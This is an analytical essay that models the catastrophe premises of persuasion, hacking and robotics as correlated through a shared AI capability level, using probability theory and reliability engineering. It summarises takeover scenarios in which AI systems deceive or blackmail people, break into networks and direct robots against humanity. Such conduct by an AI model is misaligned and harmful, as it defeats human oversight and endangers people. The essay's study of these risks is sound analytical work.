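# How a shared capability level links the premises of AI catastrophe arguments

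## Catastrophe arguments that need persuasion, hacking and robotics to be easy together

Arguments for AI catastrophe hold that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently take power from them. Many describe a scenario in which an AI system persuades people to help it, hacks into the computers it needs and, because it has no body, uses robots to do physical work. In Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, for example, AI systems recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or genuine promises, find security holes in the servers they run on, and set up manufacturing robots to build military equipment.

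These arguments require persuasion, hacking and robotics all to be easy for AI. Critics often put a probability on each of these claims, multiply them, and get a tiny number. Defenders answer that all three abilities depend on how capable the AI is in general, so if one is easy for it, the others probably are too. It is hard to say who is right while the claims are imprecise.

### Three capability premises

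A capability premise is a claim that a given AI will find some task easy by a stated date. Assigning it a sensible probability requires knowing which AI it concerns, what the AI can do, against whom and by when. In the versions below, the AI is the most capable single system at the end of 2035, with all its running copies counted as one.

1. Persuasion: using only text, voice and video, the system can get most of the officials, engineers and company staff it picks to do something they would ordinarily refuse, such as handing over access or hiding what they have seen. It needs no more than a month, and its targets have the training and workplace safeguards of 2026.
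2. Hacking: the system can break into the networks of a major government, cloud provider or power company within a month and keep control of them, against security teams and tools as good as the best of 2026.
3. Robotics: the system can direct robots in skilled physical work, such as repairing a power station or assembling more robots, in places new to it and without human help, about as fast and as reliably as trained workers.

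The month and the year are arbitrary, and other choices would change the probabilities. A maximal-capability conjunction is an argument that needs all three premises to hold at this level.

The word "easy" on its own covers far weaker claims. Karnofsky remarks in passing that weak points in computer security are common and that anyone fairly skilled can find many of them. In the same essay, he imagines AI systems infiltrating computers worldwide until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. A reader might give the remark a probability of 0.95 and the scenario 0.1, and could report either figure as the chance that hacking will be easy for AI.

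Claims about robots are even less precise. RAND, an American research organisation, warns policymakers that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. This is largely a claim about hacking, because people would already have built and sold the robots. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own. But even an AI that could design a robot would need factories, metal and electricity to build a million of them.

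How hard persuasion is depends largely on the target. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario need some human allies to rent servers and buy property, and a system that can approach millions of people only has to find the willing ones. That is a different task from winning over one particular general who has been on guard for months.

AI might also satisfy the hacking premise through numbers, even if no single copy were a better hacker than the best human. Using cost estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies would have to work together, though, and Karnofsky assumes from the outset that they would, without arguing for it.

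### What could stop a capable AI

A constraint premise is a claim that nothing outside the AI, such as defences, institutions or physical limits, will stop it. The persuasion and hacking premises above fix the opposition at its 2026 level so that they depend only on what the AI can do, and not on whether other people will have built better defences by 2035.

In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant worried about an AI that could only trade shares but was good enough at it to make trillions. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets rather than tolerate that. Both could be right, because the AI could have the ability to make trillions and still face a constraint that stopped it from doing so.

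Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, gives a longer list of obstacles. He and two colleagues at RAND asked whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could succeed. They concluded that it would fail without any one of four things: the objective itself, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the means to carry on without human support. The list explicitly includes persuasion, and control of physical systems draws on both hacking and robotics. The objective is what the AI wants, which is neither a capability nor a constraint.

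Vermeer's analysis differs from the others in its attention to physical limits. His team judged that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A few hundred megatons of certain greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get them made without international monitors stopping it. A more intelligent AI might find ways around some of these limits, but it would not change how widely people are scattered over the Earth.

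Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that once humanity has lost control it will probably not get it back, so the AI could take as long as it liked over the remaining steps. This argument assumes that humanity has already lost control, which is the step where persuasion, hacking and robotics matter most.

### The probability terms, and the critic's multiplication

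Suppose Ana and Ben commute to the same office on the same railway line. Over 100 working days, each is late on 20. Both are late on 15 days, usually because the line has broken down.

The marginal probability that Ben is late, regardless of whether Ana is, is 20 in 100, or 0.2. The joint probability that both are late is 0.15. Ben is late on 15 of Ana's 20 late days, so the conditional probability that he is late given that she is late is 0.75.

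Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other where it was. Only then does multiplying the marginals give the joint probability. Here it would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four days, when the true figure is fifteen. The rule that always works uses the conditional probability:

P(both late) = P(Ana late) × P(Ben late, given Ana late) = 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

With a third event C the same rule reads P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

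A critic might give each of the three capability premises a marginal probability of 0.31 and multiply them to get about 0.03. Each further detail lowers the result. For example, adding the premises that defences stay too weak and that physical limits do not get in the way, at 0.5 each, reduces it to about 0.007.

The critic's calculation is correct if the premises are independent. In that case, learning that an AI had taken over a government's networks and held them for weeks would not change the critic's probability of 0.31 for the persuasion premise, but few people would react to the news that way. The three marginal probabilities alone do not determine the joint probability, which could be anywhere from zero, if the premises never all came true together, to 0.31, if they always did. Choosing a better estimate than the critic's 0.03 requires some account of how the premises are connected.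 The usual account makes each premise depend on a single level of capability, and it needs its own model.

A sceptic can allow for dependence between the premises and still reach a low estimate. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates uses conditional probabilities and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

### From Bostrom's superpowers to general capability

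The idea that these abilities arrive together is older than today's language models. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on what he calls cognitive superpowers, which lists six: intelligence amplification (an AI improving its own intelligence), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Robotics is not on the list, and the nearest entry is technology research, which an AI could use to create military force. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined.

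Bostrom allows for an AI with very uneven skills and argues that some skills can produce others, so an AI strong in AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. Earlier in the book, according to *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguishes a form of superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it is good at, from its indirect reach, the tasks it could manage by first creating another form. The forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, perhaps gaining every superpower it lacks, and only then begins to prepare in secret.

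On this account, the premises become true together because an AI uses one ability to develop the others. This takes time, and the AI must first have an ability that lets it do this, such as AI research. An AI that was superb at persuasion but mediocre at AI research would have a less obvious way to develop the other abilities, though it might persuade people to do the research.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked an earlier step in a review that the reading group quotes. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormously more power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect. Perhaps, he suggested, a supercomputer will compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse. If Davis is right, intelligence gives less power than Bostrom supposed, and all three premises become less likely at once.

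Later writers put more weight on generality itself. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, starts from the fact that human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it. He argues that whatever makes this possible opened up all the sciences at once, and he expects an artificial version to do the same. He concedes that a narrow system could in principle match human work in one science, or perform open-heart surgery in messy, ordinary conditions, without the machinery for the rest. But he expects people to find the general reasoner first. The surgery example ties a task that needs skilled hands to the same general ability as physics.

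Bensinger's evidence supports some of the three premises better than others. Humans can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for it. But evolution selected for persuading other people and moving through a cluttered world over a very long time, so the human case is weaker evidence about whether general reasoning alone produces those abilities. Bensinger also expects such systems to be good at tasks outside science and engineering, but the astrophysics example is not enough to support that.

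In his six-step argument about power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system that was brilliant at strategy and engineering but ordinary at persuasion could meet this definition, so his premise about advanced capability does not require a system to excel at all of these skills.

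Other definitions require far more. *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* takes Bostrom's definition as the first premise of his argument, and that definition requires a system to exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Putting persuasion, hacking and the control of machines into a definition shortens the list of premises, but it doesn't make an AI any more likely to have these skills. An AI must still surpass humans in all three to surpass them in everything.

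### The exchange under "The bullseye framework"

In 2023, two readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the skills come together. They were commenting on "The bullseye framework", an essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Grilo (2024), in *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, summarises the essay as arguing that AI is unlikely to be able to conquer the world soon because the task is very hard, the AI will have mental flaws, and failed early attempts will put people on their guard. According to titotal, developers weed out the flaws that hurt an AI at its job and leave the rest. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed conspiracy theories, but they never hurt his chess. No one is training an AI to conquer the planet, so flaws that would hinder it at that task could remain.

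Erich Grunewald replied that developers may train for it piece by piece. He listed eight abilities that a takeover would draw on, including strategic planning, getting people to do things, cybersecurity and controlling physical systems. He pointed out that people will want AI that can run a multinational corporation, which takes much the same skills.

Another commenter objected that humans train in all these fields too, and nobody masters every one. An agent would have to be close to the best in all of them to conquer the world, and the commenter thought this extremely unlikely because it is so unlikely for a human. Grunewald agreed that an agent would need to be that capable, but he didn't think the difficulty for humans showed that it was unlikely for AI. He expected improvements on such tasks to be highly correlated in general-purpose AI. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything,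 whereas a person usually gets better at one or a few things from one year to the next.

The commenter agreed that abilities are correlated, and that people with higher IQs tend to do better at all sorts of tasks, but replied that the chance of finding one person who outperforms 99.9 percent of workers in every field on the list is still astronomically low. That chance depends heavily on the strength of the correlation. If the eight skills were independent, one person in a trillion trillion would qualify. If they were perfectly correlated, one in a thousand would, or about eight million people alive today. The commenter's judgement implies that human abilities are too loosely correlated to produce even one. On this view, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was like a child growing from ten to twenty, when everything improves, but adults then specialise, and specialised systems would likewise continue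 to lead each field.

Grunewald then asked whether the commenter meant that no AI would be vastly better than all humans in these areas, or that none would be vastly better than all humans and all other AIs. The commenter meant the latter, and agreed that unspecialised AIs might surpass even the most intelligent and specialised humans. The two therefore disagreed less than it had seemed about the three premises as stated here, which compare the AI with the people and defences of 2026. They still disagreed about whether an AI trying to take over must also outdo the other AIs of its day, which is a question about relative capability. They also did not settle how closely AI systems' skills in different fields are correlated near the top of each field, and the only evidence discussed was a comparison of two models from one company.

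## How one capability level makes the premises depend on each other

Conditional probabilities allow for dependence between the premises, but they are hard to judge. Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people may struggle to imagine properly what they would think after learning that the earlier premises were true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

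A simple probability model replaces that judgement with separate judgements about how capable AI is likely to be and how likely each premise is at a given capability level.

### The capability level and the response curves

The capability level, θ (theta), is a single number for the general ability of the most capable AI system at the end of 2035. Nobody knows what θ will be, so the model assigns a probability to each possible level.

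Each premise has a response curve, which gives the probability that the premise is true if the capability level is θ. The curve is p_A(θ) for the persuasion premise, A, and p_B(θ) for the hacking premise, B. A curve can rise gradually or jump from 0 to 1 at some threshold. It doesn't have to reach 1, because even a very capable system might fail to persuade well-trained officials.

The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the capability level is known, learning that one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the other. Some things would still be uncertain at a known capability level, such as how many undiscovered flaws government networks contain and how people react to a persuasive stranger on a video call. The model treats these remaining uncertainties as unrelated, which is a strong assumption.

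To find the marginal probability of A, take p_A(θ) at each level, weight it by the probability of that level, and add up the results. Mathematicians write this weighted average as E:

P(A) = E[p_A(θ)]

At any single level, conditional independence means that the probability of both premises is p_A(θ) × p_B(θ). Averaging this product over all the levels gives the joint probability:

P(A and B) = E[p_A(θ) × p_B(θ)]

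The critic averages each curve first and then multiplies the averages. The correct order is to multiply at each level and then average. The difference between the two answers is the covariance of the curves, written Cov, which is positive if they tend to be high at the same levels:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = E[p_A(θ) × p_B(θ)] − E[p_A(θ)] × E[p_B(θ)] = Cov(p_A(θ), p_B(θ))

### An example with two levels

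Suppose, for illustration, that capability is high with probability 0.3 and low otherwise, and that each premise has probability 0.8 if capability is high and 0.1 if it is low.

| Capability | Probability of this level | Persuasion | Hacking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Low | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.199 |

Each premise has a marginal probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and multiplying the two marginals gives 0.096. The joint probability is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.199, about twice as much. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which capability is high.

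The excess over the critic's figure is 0.103. With only two levels, it is the product of the probability of high capability, the probability of low capability, and the two premises' increases in probability from the low level to the high level. Both premises rise by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the excess is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.103.

The excess would be largest, at about 0.12, if high and low capability were equally likely. It shrinks as people become surer of the level, or if capability makes less difference to the premises. If each premise had probability 0.4 at the high level and 0.27 at the low level, its marginal probability would still be about 0.31, but the excess would be less than 0.004.

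### Why the excess is never negative when both curves rise

The proof imagines drawing the capability level twice. Let θ be the first draw and θ′ a second, independent draw from the same probabilities. Compare the two curves at the two draws and multiply the differences:

[p_A(θ) − p_A(θ′)] × [p_B(θ) − p_B(θ′)]

Both curves rise with capability, so both differences are zero or more when θ is higher than θ′, and zero or less when θ is lower. Their product is therefore never negative, and neither is its average.

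Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

p_A(θ)p_B(θ) + p_A(θ′)p_B(θ′) − p_A(θ)p_B(θ′) − p_A(θ′)p_B(θ)

The two positive terms each use a single draw, so each averages to E[p_A(θ)p_B(θ)], the joint probability. The two negative terms each combine two independent draws, so each averages to E[p_A(θ)] × E[p_B(θ)], the critic's product. The average of the whole expression is therefore twice the covariance. Since that average cannot be negative, the covariance cannot be negative either.

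In the two-level example, the draws land on different levels with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. When they do, the product of the differences is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Half of 0.42 × 0.49 is 0.103, the same excess as before.

This result is Chebyshev's association inequality. Pafnuty Chebyshev established it in 1882, according to *Chebyshev inequality* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. It holds for any probabilities over the levels and any two curves that never fall.

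### When the excess disappears or turns negative

Jakubowski (2020), in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*, proved that for two such curves the covariance is zero only if p_A(θ) or p_B(θ) is certain to take a single value.

The premises depend on each other because the capability level, θ, is uncertain. Someone who was sure that capability would be high could treat them as independent and correctly multiply 0.8 by 0.8 to get a 0.64 probability that both are true. Two people with different information about θ can therefore reasonably disagree about how much the premises depend on each other.

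The other is that one curve is flat over the levels that have some chance of occurring. Suppose the hacking premise had probability 0.95 at every level that AI might plausibly reach by 2035. Learning that the premise was true would then give no information about θ, even if the curve was much lower for the weaker systems of the past. Robotics could also have a flat curve, if progress depended on batteries and mechanical hands and general capability made no difference.

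If one curve rises and the other falls, the two differences in the proof have opposite signs, so the covariance is zero or negative. *A Probabilistic Sign Rule for Quotients of Positive Series and Integral Transforms* (2026) includes a proof of both cases. For example, the curve for the premise that defences stay too weak might fall if defenders can use the same AI. A curve that rises and then falls could make the covariance positive or negative, depending on which capability levels are most likely.

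Conditional independence can also fail. A developer has limited computing power and a limited number of engineers, so work on robotics might come at the expense of persuasion. Two systems with the same θ could then have opposite strengths. The commenter under *The bullseye framework* who expected AI systems to specialise had something like this in mind. The excess now has a second term:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = Cov(p_A(θ), p_B(θ)) + E[Cov(A, B given θ)]

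The new term is the dependence that remains between the premises at each capability level, averaged over levels, with a true premise counted as 1 and a false one as 0. Competition makes this term negative, and strong enough competition can make the whole excess negative even though both curves rise.

In the two-level example, competition between the abilities could not push the joint probability below the critic's 0.096. When capability is high, each premise is false with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one is false is at most 0.4, and the probability that both are true is at least 0.6. The joint probability is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, well above the critic's figure. But if each premise had only a 0.5 probability of being true at the high level, competition could in principle reduce the joint probability to zero. A defender who thinks that even very capable AI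 has only an even chance of each ability therefore needs a better argument that the abilities don't compete.

### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the same structure in *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), he proposed that when two events are correlated but neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes each of them more likely. The events are also independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present. Together, these conditions imply that the events are positively correlated, which is the two-level version of Chebyshev's result.

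Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Each actor then falls ill with probability 0.17. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.029 that both are ill, but the true figure is 0.073. Tainted food raises the probability of each illness by as much as high capability raises the probability of each premise in the AI example, but the gap between the true figure and the product is only 0.044 because tainted food is rarer than high capability. The critic's error is still larger here as a ratio, since the true figure is about two and a half times the product.

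Defenders of catastrophe arguments infer a correlation from a common cause, the reverse of Reichenbach's inference, and for this they need conditional independence. Calling capability a common cause does not establish that independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* explains that some common causes fail to meet Reichenbach's conditions.

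The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory in which a process produces a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Even if we know that the process has started, the chemical and the pollutant appear together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that conditional independence would give. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists.

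A less extreme version of the problem seems likely for AI. Hackers often trick employees into revealing passwords, so a system that was unusually good at deception for its general level would probably be better at both hacking and persuasion. The two premises would then depend on each other even when θ is known, and the probability that both are true would be higher than the model predicts.

A similar problem comes from describing capability as just "high" or "low". Suppose the high range consists of two equally likely levels, and each premise has probability 0.6 at one and 1 at the other. The average is still 0.8, but the probability of both premises, given high capability, is 0.68 instead of 0.64. The overall joint probability rises from 0.199 to 0.211. The two-level example is exact only if each premise's probability is constant within each level.

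### Independently written programs that fail together

Engineers encountered the same arithmetic in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. To guard against programming errors, separate teams can write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions will rarely fail at the same time. If each of two versions fails once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million uses.

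*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this calculation is usually too optimistic, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder to program for than others. An aircraft's software, for example, has a harder job when landing in violent winds than in level flight. Eckhardt and Lee measured an input's difficulty by the proportion of potential programmers whose programs would fail on it. The input in their model corresponds to the capability level, its difficulty to the response curve, and a program's failure to a premise being true.

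Two independently chosen programs fail independently on any given input. On an input chosen at random, they both fail more often than the product of their failure probabilities, and the excess is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. It is zero only if every input that might occur is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in practice. They pointed out that anyone who assumes independent failures implicitly assumes equal difficulty. Similarly, a critic who multiplies 0.31 by 0.31 treats each premise as having probability 0.31 at every capability level.

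The size of this effect varies widely. Eckhardt and Lee compared their programs to a pair of coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with both conditions equally likely. The probability of two tails is 0.26, barely above the 0.25 that independence would give. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability of about 0.00003. The model gives 0.0037, more than a hundred times as much, because nearly all the failures come from two rare but difficult inputs.

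Another of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations covers software versions that decide by majority vote. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the probability of failure below one in a billion, but when difficulty varies between inputs, it would take seventeen.

An engineer named Hughes developed a similar model for hardware in 1987. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains it with two emergency cooling pumps, either of which can do the job. If each pump fails with probability 0.1 in every environment, both fail with probability 0.01. But if one environment in ten destroys every pump and the rest destroy none, the pumps always fail together. Each still fails with probability 0.1, but the probability that both fail is now also 0.1, so the second pump is useless. If persuasion and hacking had a hard threshold at the same capability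 level, the two premises would be like the pumps in the second case, because either could be true only if the other was.

An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 supports the prediction about software. They had 27 versions of a program written and ran each on a million test cases. The results clearly showed that the versions did not fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Dependence had reduced the benefit of extra versions without removing it. Similarly, the joint probability in the two-level example is 0.199, which is above the critic's 0.096 but below the 0.31 for either premise alone, so a catastrophe argument that needs both premises is still weaker than one that needs only persuasion.

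### Premises with different response curves

Eckhardt and Lee's programs come from the same population of programmers, so they share one difficulty curve. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty curve, and the excess of joint failures over the independent rate is the covariance of the two curves. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

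Littlewood and Miller calculated this correlation from two experiments. It was positive for Knight and Leveson's programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

The capability premises are closer to Littlewood and Miller's version, because persuasion and robotics need not have the same response curve. If both curves rise with θ, the covariance cannot be negative, but it can be much smaller than it would be for identical curves. Suppose persuasion becomes easier at a lower capability level than robotics does:

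| Capability | Probability of this level | Persuasion | Robotics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weighted average | | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.220 |

Multiplying the marginals gives 0.161, so the excess is 0.059, compared with 0.103 when the curves were the same. The critic's answer is now too low by about a quarter instead of about a half. The joint probability has risen slightly because persuasion has become more likely.

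### One capability level or several

Psychologists use a very similar model for exams. A student's ability takes the place of θ, and each question has a response curve giving the probability of a correct answer at each level of ability. Rosenbaum (1984), in *Testing the Conditional Independence and Monotonicity Assumptions of Item Response Theory*, proved that if the curves never fall as ability rises and the answers are conditionally independent, no two questions can be negatively correlated, even among students with the same score on the remaining questions. Researchers can use this result to test the assumptions. Rosenbaum did so with real data and could reject conditional independence whatever the shape of the rising curves. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, extended the result to a broader class of models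 with a single underlying number.

Correlated answers do not show that a single ability produced them. Ellis and Sijtsma (2023), in *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models*, describe a ten-question exam in which five questions depend on one ability and five on another, unrelated ability. No two questions are negatively correlated, so checking only for negative correlations would not reveal that the single-ability model is wrong. If the two abilities were loosely related, every pair of questions could be positively correlated. Likewise, AI systems' scores in hacking and persuasion could be positively correlated even if they reflected several distinct capabilities.

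The defenders' argument can still hold if θ is a list of capabilities instead of a single number. The excess would never be negative as long as the capabilities were associated and no premise became less likely as any of them rose. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1967), in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, call quantities associated if any two functions of them that never fall as any of the quantities rises have a covariance of zero or more. Independent quantities meet this condition, so the excess could be zero. If persuasion depended only on skill with language and robotics only on skill with physical movement, and these two skills were independent, multiplying the marginal probabilities would give the right answer for that pair.

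## The probability of many premises together, and of at least one

The critic's error grows as an argument gains premises. If every premise has the same response curve, p(θ), the joint probability of n premises is the average of p(θ)ⁿ over the capability levels. The critic's product is the marginal probability raised to the power n. In the two-level example, the two methods give these figures:

| Premises | Critic's product | Joint probability | Ratio |
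|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.199 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.154 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0009 | 0.079 | 89 |
| 10 | 0.000008 | 0.032 | 3,900 |

Suppose AI has a 0.3 probability of reaching a high capability level, and each premise has a probability of 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the premises are otherwise independent, the probability that three of them all hold is 0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.154. For six premises, the probability is about one in thirteen, but a critic who multiplies their overall probabilities of 0.31 each gets less than one in a thousand.

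The joint probability still falls as premises are added, because the ceiling in this example is 0.8, so each premise has a one in five chance of being false even if capability is high. From the third premise on, almost all of the joint probability comes from the high level, so each further premise removes about a fifth of what is left. Twenty premises have a joint probability of only 0.003. Defenders therefore can't add premises without lowering the joint probability, even if all the premises depend on capability.

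Constraint premises lower the joint probability even more if they are independent of θ. Adding the two about defences and physical limits, at 0.5 each, reduces it from 0.154 to 0.039. That is still five times the critic's 0.007, but the whole difference comes from the three capability premises.

### The Fréchet bounds

However strongly the premises depend on each other, the probability that all of them are true (their joint probability) can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. The probability that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being false, so the joint probability is at least 1 minus that sum, or zero if the sum is more than 1. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

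If three premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all are true lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.73, so the critic's method is off by at most about 0.17. With ten premises at 0.9 each, the bounds are 0 and 0.9, and the product is 0.35. Dependence matters most when an argument has many premises or when each one is doubtful, as with the critic's three premises at 0.31 each.

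### Hard thresholds on one scale

The joint probability reaches the upper bound if every premise has a hard threshold at a known capability level. Suppose AI has a 0.5 probability of reaching the level at which hacking becomes easy, 0.3 for persuasion and 0.2 for robotics. Any AI capable enough for robotics is then also capable enough for the other two, so all three premises are true with probability 0.2, whereas multiplying the probabilities as if the premises were independent gives 0.03.

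In this case the joint probability equals the probability of the most demanding premise, and easier premises don't lower it. Adding a fourth premise at 0.6 would leave the joint probability at 0.2, although the critic's product would fall to 0.018. Adding one at 0.05 would reduce the joint probability to 0.05. A critic of such an argument would do better to look for its most demanding premise than to count its premises. Evidence that hacking is easier than people think would do little to help a defender, because the robotics premise would still keep the joint probability at 0.2.

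This result holds only if the thresholds are known, and nobody knows how capable an AI must be to manage repairs at a power station or win over a ministry's staff.

### Uncertain thresholds, and why ten premises can have probability 1/11

Suppose instead that each task's threshold is as uncertain as the capability level θ, with θ and every threshold drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A premise is true if θ is above its task's threshold. Each premise then has even odds, because θ and the threshold are equally likely to be the higher draw.

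Ten premises are all true only if θ is the highest of eleven independent draws. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the highest, so the joint probability is 1/11. If the premises were independent, it would be 1/1024.

The response curve leads to the same answer. At a given θ, the probability that a premise is true is the proportion of the bell curve that lies below θ, which is θ's percentile. A randomly drawn θ is as likely to fall in one percentile as in any other, so p(θ) is uniform: every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The joint probability of n premises is then

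E[p(θ)ⁿ] = ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

Each additional premise reduces the joint probability by a smaller fraction than the one before. The second reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of a third, while the eleventh reduces it from 1/11 to 1/12, a drop of a twelfth. The model sets no ceiling below 1 on a premise's probability, which comes close to 1 at the highest capability levels.

Statisticians call this a one-factor normal model. The amounts by which θ exceeds any two thresholds are correlated because both depend on θ. Their correlation, ρ, is the share of the uncertainty in each amount (measured as variance) that comes from the capability level rather than the threshold. It is 0.5 when the capability level and the threshold are equally uncertain.

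For other correlations, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020) proved in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex* that the joint probability falls roughly as n^(1−1/ρ) for large n, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of premises roughly halves the joint probability at a correlation of 0.5 and divides it by about eight at 0.25. If the premises were independent, going from ten to twenty would divide it by 1,024.

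For ten premises with even odds, a formula that they quote from an earlier paper by Steck gives these values:

| Correlation | Probability that all ten are true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 makes the critic's answer too low by a factor of 27. But 0.027 is still a small probability, so showing that the premises are somewhat correlated is not enough to show that they are probably all true.

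The pairs of premises need not be equally correlated. Perhaps hacking and persuasion both depend heavily on general capability, with a correlation of 0.7, while robotics has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them. For three premises with even odds, Pinasco and colleagues give a formula that allows for this:

P(all three) = 1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁₂ + arcsin ρ₁₃ + arcsin ρ₂₃) / 4π

The result is 0.22, compared with 0.125 if the premises were independent and 0.25 if every correlation were 0.5. No similar formula is known for four or more premises. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026), a paper in theoretical computer science, proves a lower bound that holds for any number of premises and any pattern of correlations. The bound can be far below the true value. For ten premises with every correlation at 0.5, the bound is 0.013 and the true value is 0.091.

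The thresholds might also be correlated. If forecasters have underestimated how hard one of these tasks is, they may have underestimated the others for the same reason. This correlation would raise the joint probability further, even if θ were known.

### Why the highest capability levels dominate long arguments

If each premise has probability 0.5 at some capability level, the probability that ten of them are all true at that level is about 0.001. At a level where each has probability 0.9, it is about 0.35. All the premises of a ten-premise argument are therefore over 350 times as likely to be true at the second level as at the first, while a single premise is less than twice as likely.

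In the model with uncertain thresholds, the top tenth of capability levels accounts for 19 percent of the probability that one premise is true and 69 percent of the probability that all ten are true. So in most scenarios where all the premises of a long argument are true, AI turns out far more capable than expected.

This makes long arguments very sensitive to assumptions that hardly affect short ones. In the variant of the two-level example that splits high capability into two equally likely levels, each premise has probability 0.6 at one level and 1 at the other. Each premise's marginal probability stays at 0.31, and the joint probability of three premises rises only from 0.154 to 0.183. But the joint probability of ten rises from 0.032 to 0.151, and adding more premises barely reduces it, because there is a 0.15 probability that capability reaches the level at which every premise is certain.

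Two people could agree on the probability of each premise, and roughly on the probability that any given three are all true, yet differ by a factor of five on the probability that all ten are true. They would be disagreeing about how likely AI is to become capable enough to do all of these tasks. Evidence about moderately capable systems would do little to settle that disagreement.

Bates also points out that if every step must come true, worlds with very low risk will outnumber worlds with very high risk. He takes an optimistic view of this, but admits that a pessimist could reply that where the risk is not low, it is probably much higher than people expect. The two-level example has both features. The joint probability of three premises is 0.51 if capability is high and about 0.001 if it is low, and neither value is close to the average of 0.154.

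### Arguments in which any one route is enough

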